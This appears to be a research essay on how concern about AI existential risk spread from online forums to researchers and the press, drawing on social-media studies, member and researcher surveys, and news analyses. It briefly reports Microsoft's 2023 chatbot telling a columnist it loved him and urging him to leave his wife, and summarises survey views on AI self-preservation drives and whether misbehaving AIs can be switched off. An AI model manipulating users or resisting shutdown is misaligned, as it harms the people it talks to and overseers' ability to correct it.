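He ranked authors with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. He treated each comment as a link from the commenter to the author of the post, so a comment counted for more if the commenter also got a lot of attention. A Centre for Effective Altruism employee came first, but his job is to encourage discussion on the forum. Two other writers had 8.9 and 6.2 times the score of Open Philanthropy, which came 37th. Open Philanthropy pays for much of the work discussed there, so a ranking based on comments is a poor guide to power. The ranking also counts comments the same way whether a post persuades people or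 annoys them.

Keyword counts can mislead too. In July 2025 the word "nematode" was more popular on the forum than "existential risk", because some members were writing a lot about the welfare of tiny soil animals. But people who worry about AI often write "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or "takeover" instead of "existential risk". When Brooks had a language model summarise each month of 2025, AI dominated several of the summaries. January's main theme was that AI was advancing faster than expected, and March's was that major organisations were turning towards AGI.

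Brooks also gave Google's Gemini model a large sample of the forum and asked it to describe the forum's "egregore", an occult term for a group mind. Gemini compared forecasts of AI to debates about the date of the rapture, and AI developers to priests. Some outsiders have described the AI safety community in similar terms, but the occult wording of the request made an answer in religious language likely.

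His colleague Alejandro Botas asked whether the forum rewards good reasoning. He had language models grade a quarter of the posts since 2024, and found that better models' grades matched karma more closely. Botas took this as a sign that the grades partly measured real quality, though he called karma a flawed stand-in for it. But readers and models could also both favor a certain style of writing. To separate quality from style, he would need grades from people outside the community, and he suggested recruiting philosophers.

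The same fellowship produced a map of AI discussion on X. It began with about 50 hand-picked accounts and used their following lists to find others. A language model then summarised the views of about 740 people from 400,000 of their posts, and these summaries fell into five groups. One group thought superintelligence would kill everyone by default. Another also expected catastrophic risks, but thought good institutions and engineering could manage them. The third wanted to build AGI as fast as possible, and the fourth cared most about keeping AI open to everyone. The fifth doubted that current methods would lead to AGI and worried more about present harms.

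The map left out anyone with more than 300,000 followers, so it describes a community of specialists better than it describes what most people on X see. Posts on X also vary widely in reach, which a simple count doesn't show. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) compared posts that gave the employers' side of layoffs linked to AI with posts that gave the workers' side. On its measure of amplification, the median post scored 1,483 for the employers' side and 220 for the workers' side.

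The fellows also compared these specialists with a wider public. The main disagreements in a set of hand-picked essays about the future of AI included how fast AI would progress, which existential risk was greatest and how hard alignment would be. The discussion was more basic on Bluesky, a social network popular with the American left. The fellow who searched about 500,000 posts there struggled to find any that clearly described AI as a force for good. Opinions on Truth Social, which is popular with the right, were more varied.

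The exact figures are less reliable. The write-up reported that 64% of claims on Bluesky and 15% on Truth Social were "very negative", but a reader pointed out that its graph seemed to show something different. The model that extracted the claims also took some jokes literally. One of the fellows replied that the work was exploratory, but that he was much more confident about the lack of enthusiasm on Bluesky.

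### Accelerationists and "doomers"

The best-known quarrel about AI on X is between accelerationists and the people they call "doomers" or "decels" (short for decelerationists). One founder of effective accelerationism, which began in 2022, posted as Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him in 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto arguing that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Opponents of accelerationism answer that extinction would be worse than a delayed cure, because humanity could not recover from it. Many accelerationists also fear that rules meant to prevent a catastrophe would leave a few companies and governments in control of AI.

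These arguments are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would lead to 10 million deaths that new medicines could have prevented. That is about one death for every 800 people now alive. If the delay also lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 800, or 0.125 percentage points, it would save more lives than it lost, on average. An accelerationist could accept this calculation and still oppose the delay, because she might think it would lower the risk by less than that, or raise it by letting a more reckless developer get ahead. The calculation also wouldn't persuade the few accelerationists who wouldn't mind if machines eventually replaced humanity.

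Some accelerationists also believe that talking about the future helps bring it about. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) connects the movement with "hyperstition", a blend of "hype" and "superstition". The philosopher Nick Land used the word for ideas that influence the world they describe, and thought capitalism was especially sensitive to them because confidence has economic effects. If this is right, cheerful posts about AI could speed up its development by attracting investors. Some AI safety researchers had worried that their own warnings would do the same.

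*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) argues that there are more than two sides, and the five groups on X support this. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which notes that there are still few large studies of how people talk about AI, cites one that proposed four narratives in the news: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate harms to society, and a balance of risks. Someone whose main concern is biased hiring software may think that accelerationists and "doomers" both distract from it.

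### Hostility on Reddit

In the first months after ChatGPT's release, most people on the large platforms were discussing things other than AI risk. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 3 million tweets from January 2019 to March 2023. Most were positive, but illustrators were strongly negative because companies had used artists' work to build image generators. The researchers searched for the names of AI products, so they would have missed tweets about superintelligence that didn't name a product.

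*Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sorted 33,912 Reddit comments into topics. The comments came from the six months after ChatGPT's release. A fifth were from r/singularity, and about 2% were from the unofficial subreddit for Scott Alexander's readers. The largest topic was whether AI could be conscious or intelligent. Job losses ranked tenth, and none of the ten largest topics was specifically about extinction.

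Since then, Reddit users have set up boards dedicated to attacking AI, defending it or arguing about it. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 21 of these boards and four general ones, including r/ChatGPT and r/singularity, over the period from ChatGPT's release to June 2026. They used a language model to judge whether each of about 336,000 posts was toxic, meaning so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that a reader would be likely to leave the discussion. In a test on posts that people had already labelled, the model identified 79% of the toxic ones, but about a quarter of the posts it labelled toxic were not.

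On the boards devoted to the conflict, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% on the general boards. The rate was 35.6% on pro-AI boards and 29.1% on anti-AI boards, but it varied so much from board to board that this difference could easily be due to chance. On pro-AI boards, 67.2% of the toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI, and on anti-AI boards, 46.5% attacked people who support it. On the general boards, 67.5% of the toxic posts attacked AI systems or the companies that make them.

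Zhang and colleagues counted 124 posts on the conflict boards in January 2023 and 4,712 in January 2026, leaving out deleted and very short ones. The toxic share of posts rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024, then stayed near that level. In March 2025, OpenAI's new image generator set off an argument about pictures in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli. The number of posts rose by 141%, but the toxic share hardly changed. News seems to have brought more people into the conflict without making the average post more toxic.

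Little of this hostility was about extinction. The largest boards on both sides argue mostly about AI-generated art, and r/AIDangers, which discusses existential risk, supplied less than 4% of the posts on anti-AI boards. When Zhang and colleagues searched the conflict boards for practical ways of resisting AI, they found 434 mentions of Nightshade, a tool that alters pictures to damage the AI models that learn from them, and two of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Their search was much better at finding tools than campaigns, but the gap is still large. Anti-AI feeling on Reddit is therefore a poor measure of the forums' influence, because most of it comes from artists who have their own reasons to be angry.

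Even on boards about the dangers of AI, existential risk was one subject among several. In the study of r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction described earlier, 12.3% of the posts that Zhu and colleagues classified were about alignment, existential risk or AI acting on its own. Another 14.9% were about addiction to chatbots or chatbots replacing other relationships. These shares depend heavily on the choice of boards, since one of the two is for people who use chatbots compulsively.

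Selection probably explains much of the difference between the conflict boards and the general ones, because people who enjoy a fight can go to a board set up for one. Moderators can strengthen the effect. In 2023, the moderators of an anti-AI board announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand while the bots that usually did it were down. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to find out whether the boards also make people angrier.

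### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses the Lex Fridman podcast to study why people disagree about AI. It covers 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026, of Fridman's long interviews with scientists, company heads and other public figures. Two language models separately broke each guest's reasoning about AI into a conclusion and the claims that supported it, and a third combined their answers. The models also added claims that a guest had left unstated but needed for the argument to work.

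The researchers sorted the claims into five kinds: definitions, facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, and values. They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, even when the guests had never met, and looked for where the arguments diverged. A "root" disagreement doesn't depend on another. For example, two people might disagree about whether engineers will have time to fix AI because they disagree about whether it will improve gradually. Only the disagreement about gradual improvement is a root.

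The researchers paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same person, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The table compares the claims in the arguments with the root disagreements. Definitions made up the small remainder.

| Kind of claim | Share of all claims | Share of root disagreements |
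|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts. Guests stated many facts but seldom disagreed about them, and they disagreed about values even less often.

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both think extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argues that people have always developed defences against new technologies. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because such control would require extremely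 complex software that never fails.

The pattern was different for other subjects. Guests who discussed jobs mostly disagreed about forecasts, such as whether new work would replace the old as it has in the past. Values seemed to matter more when they discussed AI companions. One guest might say that a chatbot makes people less lonely, and another might reply that people still shouldn't want that kind of relationship. The researchers had too few of these arguments to be sure of the difference.

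People often leave their values unstated, so a study of transcripts could easily miss them. The language models classified 42.5% of guests' claims about values as unstated, and Koçak and colleagues included these in the comparison. But a model may fill such gaps with the most common values, which would make opponents look more alike than they are. Guests may also have reasons they don't give on a podcast. And the researchers counted all disagreements equally, though one dispute about how much future generations matter could affect someone's conclusion more than five about engineering.

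The thousands of pairs also come from only 193 conclusions, so a guest who drew several conclusions counts many times. After the researchers allowed for this, disagreements about causes were still somewhere between 6 and 17 percentage points more common than the mix of claims would predict. An earlier project, in which people with opposing views discussed AI risk for months, also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

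If this is right, evidence could change people's minds about AI risk, and a forum could influence them with explanations of how a catastrophe would happen. Twelve guests gave some version of the most common explanation among the pessimists, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. Yudkowsky, who had made that argument online for years, appeared on the podcast in 2023, but Koçak and colleagues didn't try to find out where guests had got their ideas.

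## What surveys of forum members and AI researchers show

Surveys can reveal what people believe even if they never post. LessWrong members have surveyed one another since 2009, but the number who answer has varied from about 3,000 in 2016 to 558 in 2023. Volunteers recruit respondents by posting a link on the site. *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025) set out a plan to keep the latest survey open throughout December. The link would almost certainly have reached people who visit LessWrong every day, but it would have missed anyone who gave up on the site in November.

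The people who answer also change from year to year. *2022 Survey Results* gives the ages of about 185 respondents, of whom nearly half were in their twenties and 31% in their thirties. The average age was 27 in the surveys from 2009 to 2014 and 28 in 2016. If the same people had kept answering, the average would have risen to 34 by 2016, so older members must have left or stopped answering surveys while younger ones joined. That turnover alone could change the average opinion between two surveys. Organisers have sometimes asked for a personal code to match one person's answers across years, but this works only for people who answer at least twice.

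In the 2013 survey, more forum members chose an engineered pandemic than AI as the disaster most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100. If the forum was persuading its readers, after four years it had not yet persuaded most of them to put AI first.

*ACX Survey Results 2025*, from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports 5,975 respondents, more than ten times as many as answered LessWrong's 2023 survey. The larger sample gives more precise figures for the sort of reader who fills in surveys, but it doesn't show how other readers would have answered.

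### What effective altruists put first

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has run the main survey of effective altruists for years. It recruits through the movement's newsletters, forum and local groups, and usually gets about 2,000 to 3,500 responses. Through the 2010s, global poverty remained the most popular single cause, though its lead shrank as AI gained support. The wording of the question affected which cause ranked first. In 2019, poverty ranked first when respondents considered causes one by one, but when they had to choose a single broad area, the long-term future, which included preventing human extinction, got the most votes, with 41%.

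The 2019 survey also contains some of the best evidence of influence. About 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining the movement, and a little over half of these changes were towards the long-term future. Those respondents came to prioritise the long-term future after joining, rather than joining because they already did. However, respondents were relying on memory, and the survey missed anyone who had quit because they disliked the movement's direction. Someone who moved from poverty to AI may also have been influenced as much by AlphaGo as by other members.

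Committed members may have different priorities from casual ones. Rethink Priorities' 2020 survey found that highly engaged effective altruists favoured long-term causes more than less engaged ones did. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, got a different result when it surveyed about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers. In the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company's team argued that nearly all the effective altruists in its sample were highly engaged but still lukewarm about long-term causes.

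AE Studio also asked respondents to guess what the community believed, and their guesses were closer to the 2020 finding than to their own answers. Members may have overestimated one another's enthusiasm for long-term causes, a case of pluralistic ignorance. Or their guesses about the movement may have been right, and the sample may have been unrepresentative.

### AI Impacts and the researchers

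Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have surveyed AI researchers four times. They invite people who have published at leading AI conferences, few of whom have an obvious connection with the forums. AI Impacts kept almost all the questions the same from 2016 to 2023, which makes the rounds easier to compare. In the table, "high-level machine intelligence" means AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people.

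| Year of survey | Researchers analysed | Year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance | Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, then removed people it had invited by mistake. About 90% of those invited did not answer. In the previous round, most of the groups the team compared responded at similar rates, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether worried researchers were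 more willing to answer than unworried colleagues of the same age and rank.

The main question about extinction asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Newspapers often reported the 2023 median of 5% as if researchers agreed on it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of headlines in which researchers thought there was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The average answer was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. If five researchers answer 1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the average is about 15%, but only one of them answered 5%.

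The rise in the median from 5% to 10% also exaggerates how much more worried researchers had become. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half give at least 10%. In 2024, 51% did. The average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

AI researchers remained deeply divided over the probability of AI doom. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the political commentator Hanania, the middle half of the estimates from December 2024 runs from 1% to 25%. Hanania concluded that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers added that some optimists may expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. A researcher who gives 2% for that reason might give 30% if she expected no restrictions, so a low estimate isn't necessarily an argument against regulation.

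### How the questions change the answers

In 2023 some respondents saw a version of the question limited to the next 100 years, and their median was still 5%. Others estimated the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same catastrophe, and their median was 10%. If the groups thought alike, the second figure should not be higher, since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Perhaps the wording brought a particular story to mind and made it seem more likely. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the team's finding that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, saw a risk of about 10% or more. When the team asked how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be, 38% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance.

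The effect on forecasts was larger. In 2024, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and the same chance of being able to do every occupation by 2098. These dates are 56 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

The word "catastrophic" is also easy to misread. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and can revise its answers. The 272 experts thought that, unless policies changed, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina did about that much damage.

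Many researchers who consider extinction possible also expect AI to do good. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

Few researchers seem to think about extinction unprompted. Portfolio mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. People who would put the probability of extinction at 10% if asked can still rarely think about it. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

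Researchers were almost evenly split on how fast they wanted AI to develop. Over the next five years, 34% would be most optimistic with faster progress, 34% with slower progress and 29% with the current pace. In October 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, nearly 40% of the 103 researchers in a Cybernews poll wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That poll was small and worded differently, so the two results could reflect the same level of support for slowing down.

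Grace wrote one of the best-known arguments on the forums for slowing AI down, so the survey series may be one way the community influenced outsiders. Grace took the forums' main fear seriously and put it to thousands of researchers, and journalists reported the answers as the view of the field. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Newspaper readers could have come across the forums' question without hearing of the forums.

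### What Field found among 111 experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% answered. He also contacted around 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that was funding his work. About two-thirds of the respondents who gave a career were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

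Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI experts raised in 42 earlier interviews. In the seven statements shown here, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
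|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
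| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field saw two views in the answers. People who thought of AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off and that others exaggerated the danger. People who thought of it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to try to preserve itself and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophes. The first group also tended to want AGI sooner.

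These were only tendencies, and many people held a mixture of views. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both. That is a reasonable position, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to work on it.

Field then looked at how familiar respondents were with ideas from AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Only 8% knew it well or fairly well.

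Respondents who knew more of these terms were more worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of other respondents.

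But these percentages come from very few people. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15% who agreed were four people. The safety researchers' averages are all consistent with a group of seven, and their average of 1.29 on the off switch is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven knew the term, four of the other 19 agreed, or 21%. Part of the contrast may therefore come from whether respondents work in AI safety.

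Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. His survey included a small test of that idea. Respondents read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and then rated the same statements again. One passage was a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Another came from Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, and a third from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future of AI. The fourth, included for comparison, was from a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction.

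Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Readers found Russell the most convincing. Some were irritated. One wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to extrapolating from a graph, saying he would be rich if that worked on the stock market.

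If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, a clear explanation should have made a difference. But only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Why members and outsiders differ

In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the existential risk and AI safety communities gave estimates before a summit. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, compared with 10% among the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts. The main AI Impacts question set no deadline, and the gap might have been wider if it had. But the summit's attendees had seen another 14 months of AI progress.

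Selection alone could produce a gap of this size. A quarter of the researchers in 2024 put the risk at 25% or more. If AI safety organisations had recruited only from the more worried half of AI researchers, their typical recruit would have put the risk at 25% before starting the job.

At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the discussion began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5%, twice the median at the summit. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, which may explain part of the difference. The audience was also self-selected, and worried people were probably more likely to come.

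Nobody appears to have published a survey that questions people before they discover the forums and follows them for years, including those who leave. Such a survey could measure the forums' influence. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of people worried about AI what first convinced them, either. The effective altruism surveys ask how people first heard of the movement, which may have happened years before or after they began to worry about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a panel surveyed repeatedly, but its members are experts, skilled forecasters and the general public.

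Members may also be more worried because they know the arguments better. This would still be influence, but of a kind that outsiders should take seriously. Field's correlations fit this explanation, but they would also fit if people who were already worried went on to learn the vocabulary. Similarly, someone who can define transubstantiation is more likely than average to be Catholic, which tells us little about whether the doctrine is true.

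People can accept the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. In Field's survey, 63% were unfamiliar with it, but 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, so at least 14% believed something close to the theory without being familiar with the term. Other people know the arguments very well and reject them, as Hanson did, and a survey of forum members will miss most of these people.

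The safety researchers were also much more likely than everyone else to think that existing methods could produce AGI, and much less likely to think AGI was too distant to worry about. An academic who expected AGI in 2100 might have known the arguments on LessWrong and still seen no reason to hurry. A new model could change that person's mind even if they read nothing more about safety.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at frontier laboratories that it would lead to explosive growth. The laboratory researchers may have seen evidence that others hadn't, since they could watch AI speed up their own work. But they had also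 chosen to join companies that expected enormous progress, and many stood to make money from it.

AI Impacts' surveys probably underrepresent people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. Interviews can reach them, but interviewers often find them through friends. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, filmed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released twelve of the interviews by early October 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one interviewee put the chance of extinction at about half and another at 10% or more. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and acknowledged that those with something to say were more likely to agree and that safety teams were overrepresented.

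## How AI risk became national news

Few people read surveys of AI researchers, but by 2026 anyone who followed the news had probably come across a warning that AI could end humanity, in a letter, book, article or interview. Most of these are public, so readers can check how closely each one was connected with the forums.

### From Bostrom's book to the first open letter

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, drew on the online discussions of AI risk. Bostrom had been an early contributor to Overcoming Bias, and he spent several pages on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for what an AI should aim at. Because he was also an Oxford philosopher published by a university press, people who would never have read a blog took him seriously. In August, Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.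 The following February, Sam Altman, who then ran an investment company for start-ups, recommended it in a blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded OpenAI ten months later.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, published an open letter on AI research. One of its founders was Jaan Tallinn, the donor who had first heard of the problem from Yudkowsky's institute. Thousands of people signed, including Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The letter called for research to make AI reliable and beneficial and didn't mention extinction, but the technology site CNET reported it as an effort to protect mankind from machines.

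Newspapers were writing about losing control of AI before this. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three online workers rated how optimistic each paragraph was and marked any hopes and fears it contained. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, but the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. "Doomsday" was among the keywords most associated with AI after 2010, as "chess" had been in the late 1990s.

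The tripling started from a low base, since the workers marked only 231 mentions of lost control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Some of those were probably mistakes, because a mention counted even if only one of the three workers marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marks were wrong.

The newspaper's coverage of AI began to rise steeply in late 2009. LessWrong had opened that February, but this is probably a coincidence, since the site at first barred discussion of the subject. Fast and Horvitz suggested other causes, including progress in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where computer scientists had discussed whether to limit some AI research. Horvitz had helped to organise the meeting, and most of the scientists there doubted that AI would suddenly become far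 more capable. Fear of AI therefore also reached the press through established researchers, who could get a reporter's attention without the forums.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites other studies that found a bigger rise in AI news between 2014 and 2016. Those years included Bostrom's book and the open letter, but also AlphaGo's victory and a rush of investment in AI, and most of the articles were positive.

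### The spring of 2023

ChatGPT did more than any book or letter to put AI in the news. It was connected to the forums through Paul Christiano, who had led early work on training AI systems with people's ratings, which he saw as a step towards making AI safe. OpenAI used the method to turn a language model into a chatbot that people enjoyed using. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Readers could now see an AI system behaving in ways its makers hadn't intended, and could find this unsettling without an argument about superintelligence.

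OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, which called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter attracted more than 30,000 signatories and angry criticism from researchers who studied the harms AI was already doing, according to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). These researchers thought the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers.

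Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. A week later he wrote in TIME that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die, and that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. The article was a sharp break from the habits of his community, where many people had avoided publicity for years. The next day a Fox News reporter asked about it at a White House briefing, and people in the room laughed.

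Two months later, reporters asked the same press secretary about extinction again, and this time nobody seems to have laughed. She answered that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that its risks had to be reduced first. By then, different people were giving the warning. On 1 May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, announced that he had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He said the technology's progress had changed his mind, so his case is weak evidence of the forums' influence.

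On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, as did Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was looking at the matter very carefully.

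This time the organisers were the link to the community. Open Philanthropy had given the centre millions of dollars. David Krueger came up with the idea of using a single sentence. He and Andrew Critch had suggested that embarrassment kept some academics quiet. A list of eminent names was a good way to address this, because academics who had kept quiet could now see how many colleagues agreed.

The statement also left out details people might argue about, such as how AI might cause extinction, when it might happen and what policies to adopt. A biologist worried about terrorists designing a virus could sign it alongside someone who expected a superintelligence to seize power. Newspaper readers saw the forums' conclusion on front pages, endorsed by better-known people, but not the forums' reasons for it.

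### What the coverage contained

To measure how the news changed in these months, Ryazanov and his colleagues collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. They used software to label the kind of situation each sentence described, such as a warning, a crime or a person at risk. They then picked out the labels connected with danger, and two people read 200 sentences with those labels from each period.

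| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, per month | 132 | 842 |
| Share of articles with any language of danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger labels as a share of all labels | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Danger sentences in which AI was the source of the danger (first reader, second reader) | 35%, 31% | 64%, 67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI (first reader, second reader) | 13%, 16% | 28%, 30.5% |

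The number of AI news articles containing language of danger rose from about 50 a month before ChatGPT to about 377 afterwards. If the share of AI articles with such language had stayed at 37.7%, the later figure would still have been about 317. More than four-fifths of the increase therefore came from there being more articles about AI, and the rest from a larger share of them containing such language. That share rose partly because later articles had more text about AI. They mentioned it a third more often, so each had more chances to include an alarming sentence. Google may also have favoured recent pages when the team searched for articles, which would exaggerate the growth.

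The readers' results are harder to explain away. The share of sentences about danger in which AI was the threat roughly doubled. Ryazanov and colleagues attributed this mainly to mentions of specific abuses such as fraud, and secondly to vague references to the dangers of AI. Talk of extinction would mostly fall into the vague group. The share of labels that marked warnings tripled, which is consistent with the repeated warnings from famous people that spring. The data end on 31 May 2023, so they miss nearly all the coverage of the 22-word statement.

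Extinction was also a minor theme in other counts. In *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024) proposed the four narratives described earlier, one of which is existential risk. They found a surge of AI news in 2023 and judged 46% of articles about generative AI negative, according to *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary by the Hertie School, one researcher's university. But they offered the narratives as a description of the debate, and the negative articles could be mostly about deepfakes and jobs.

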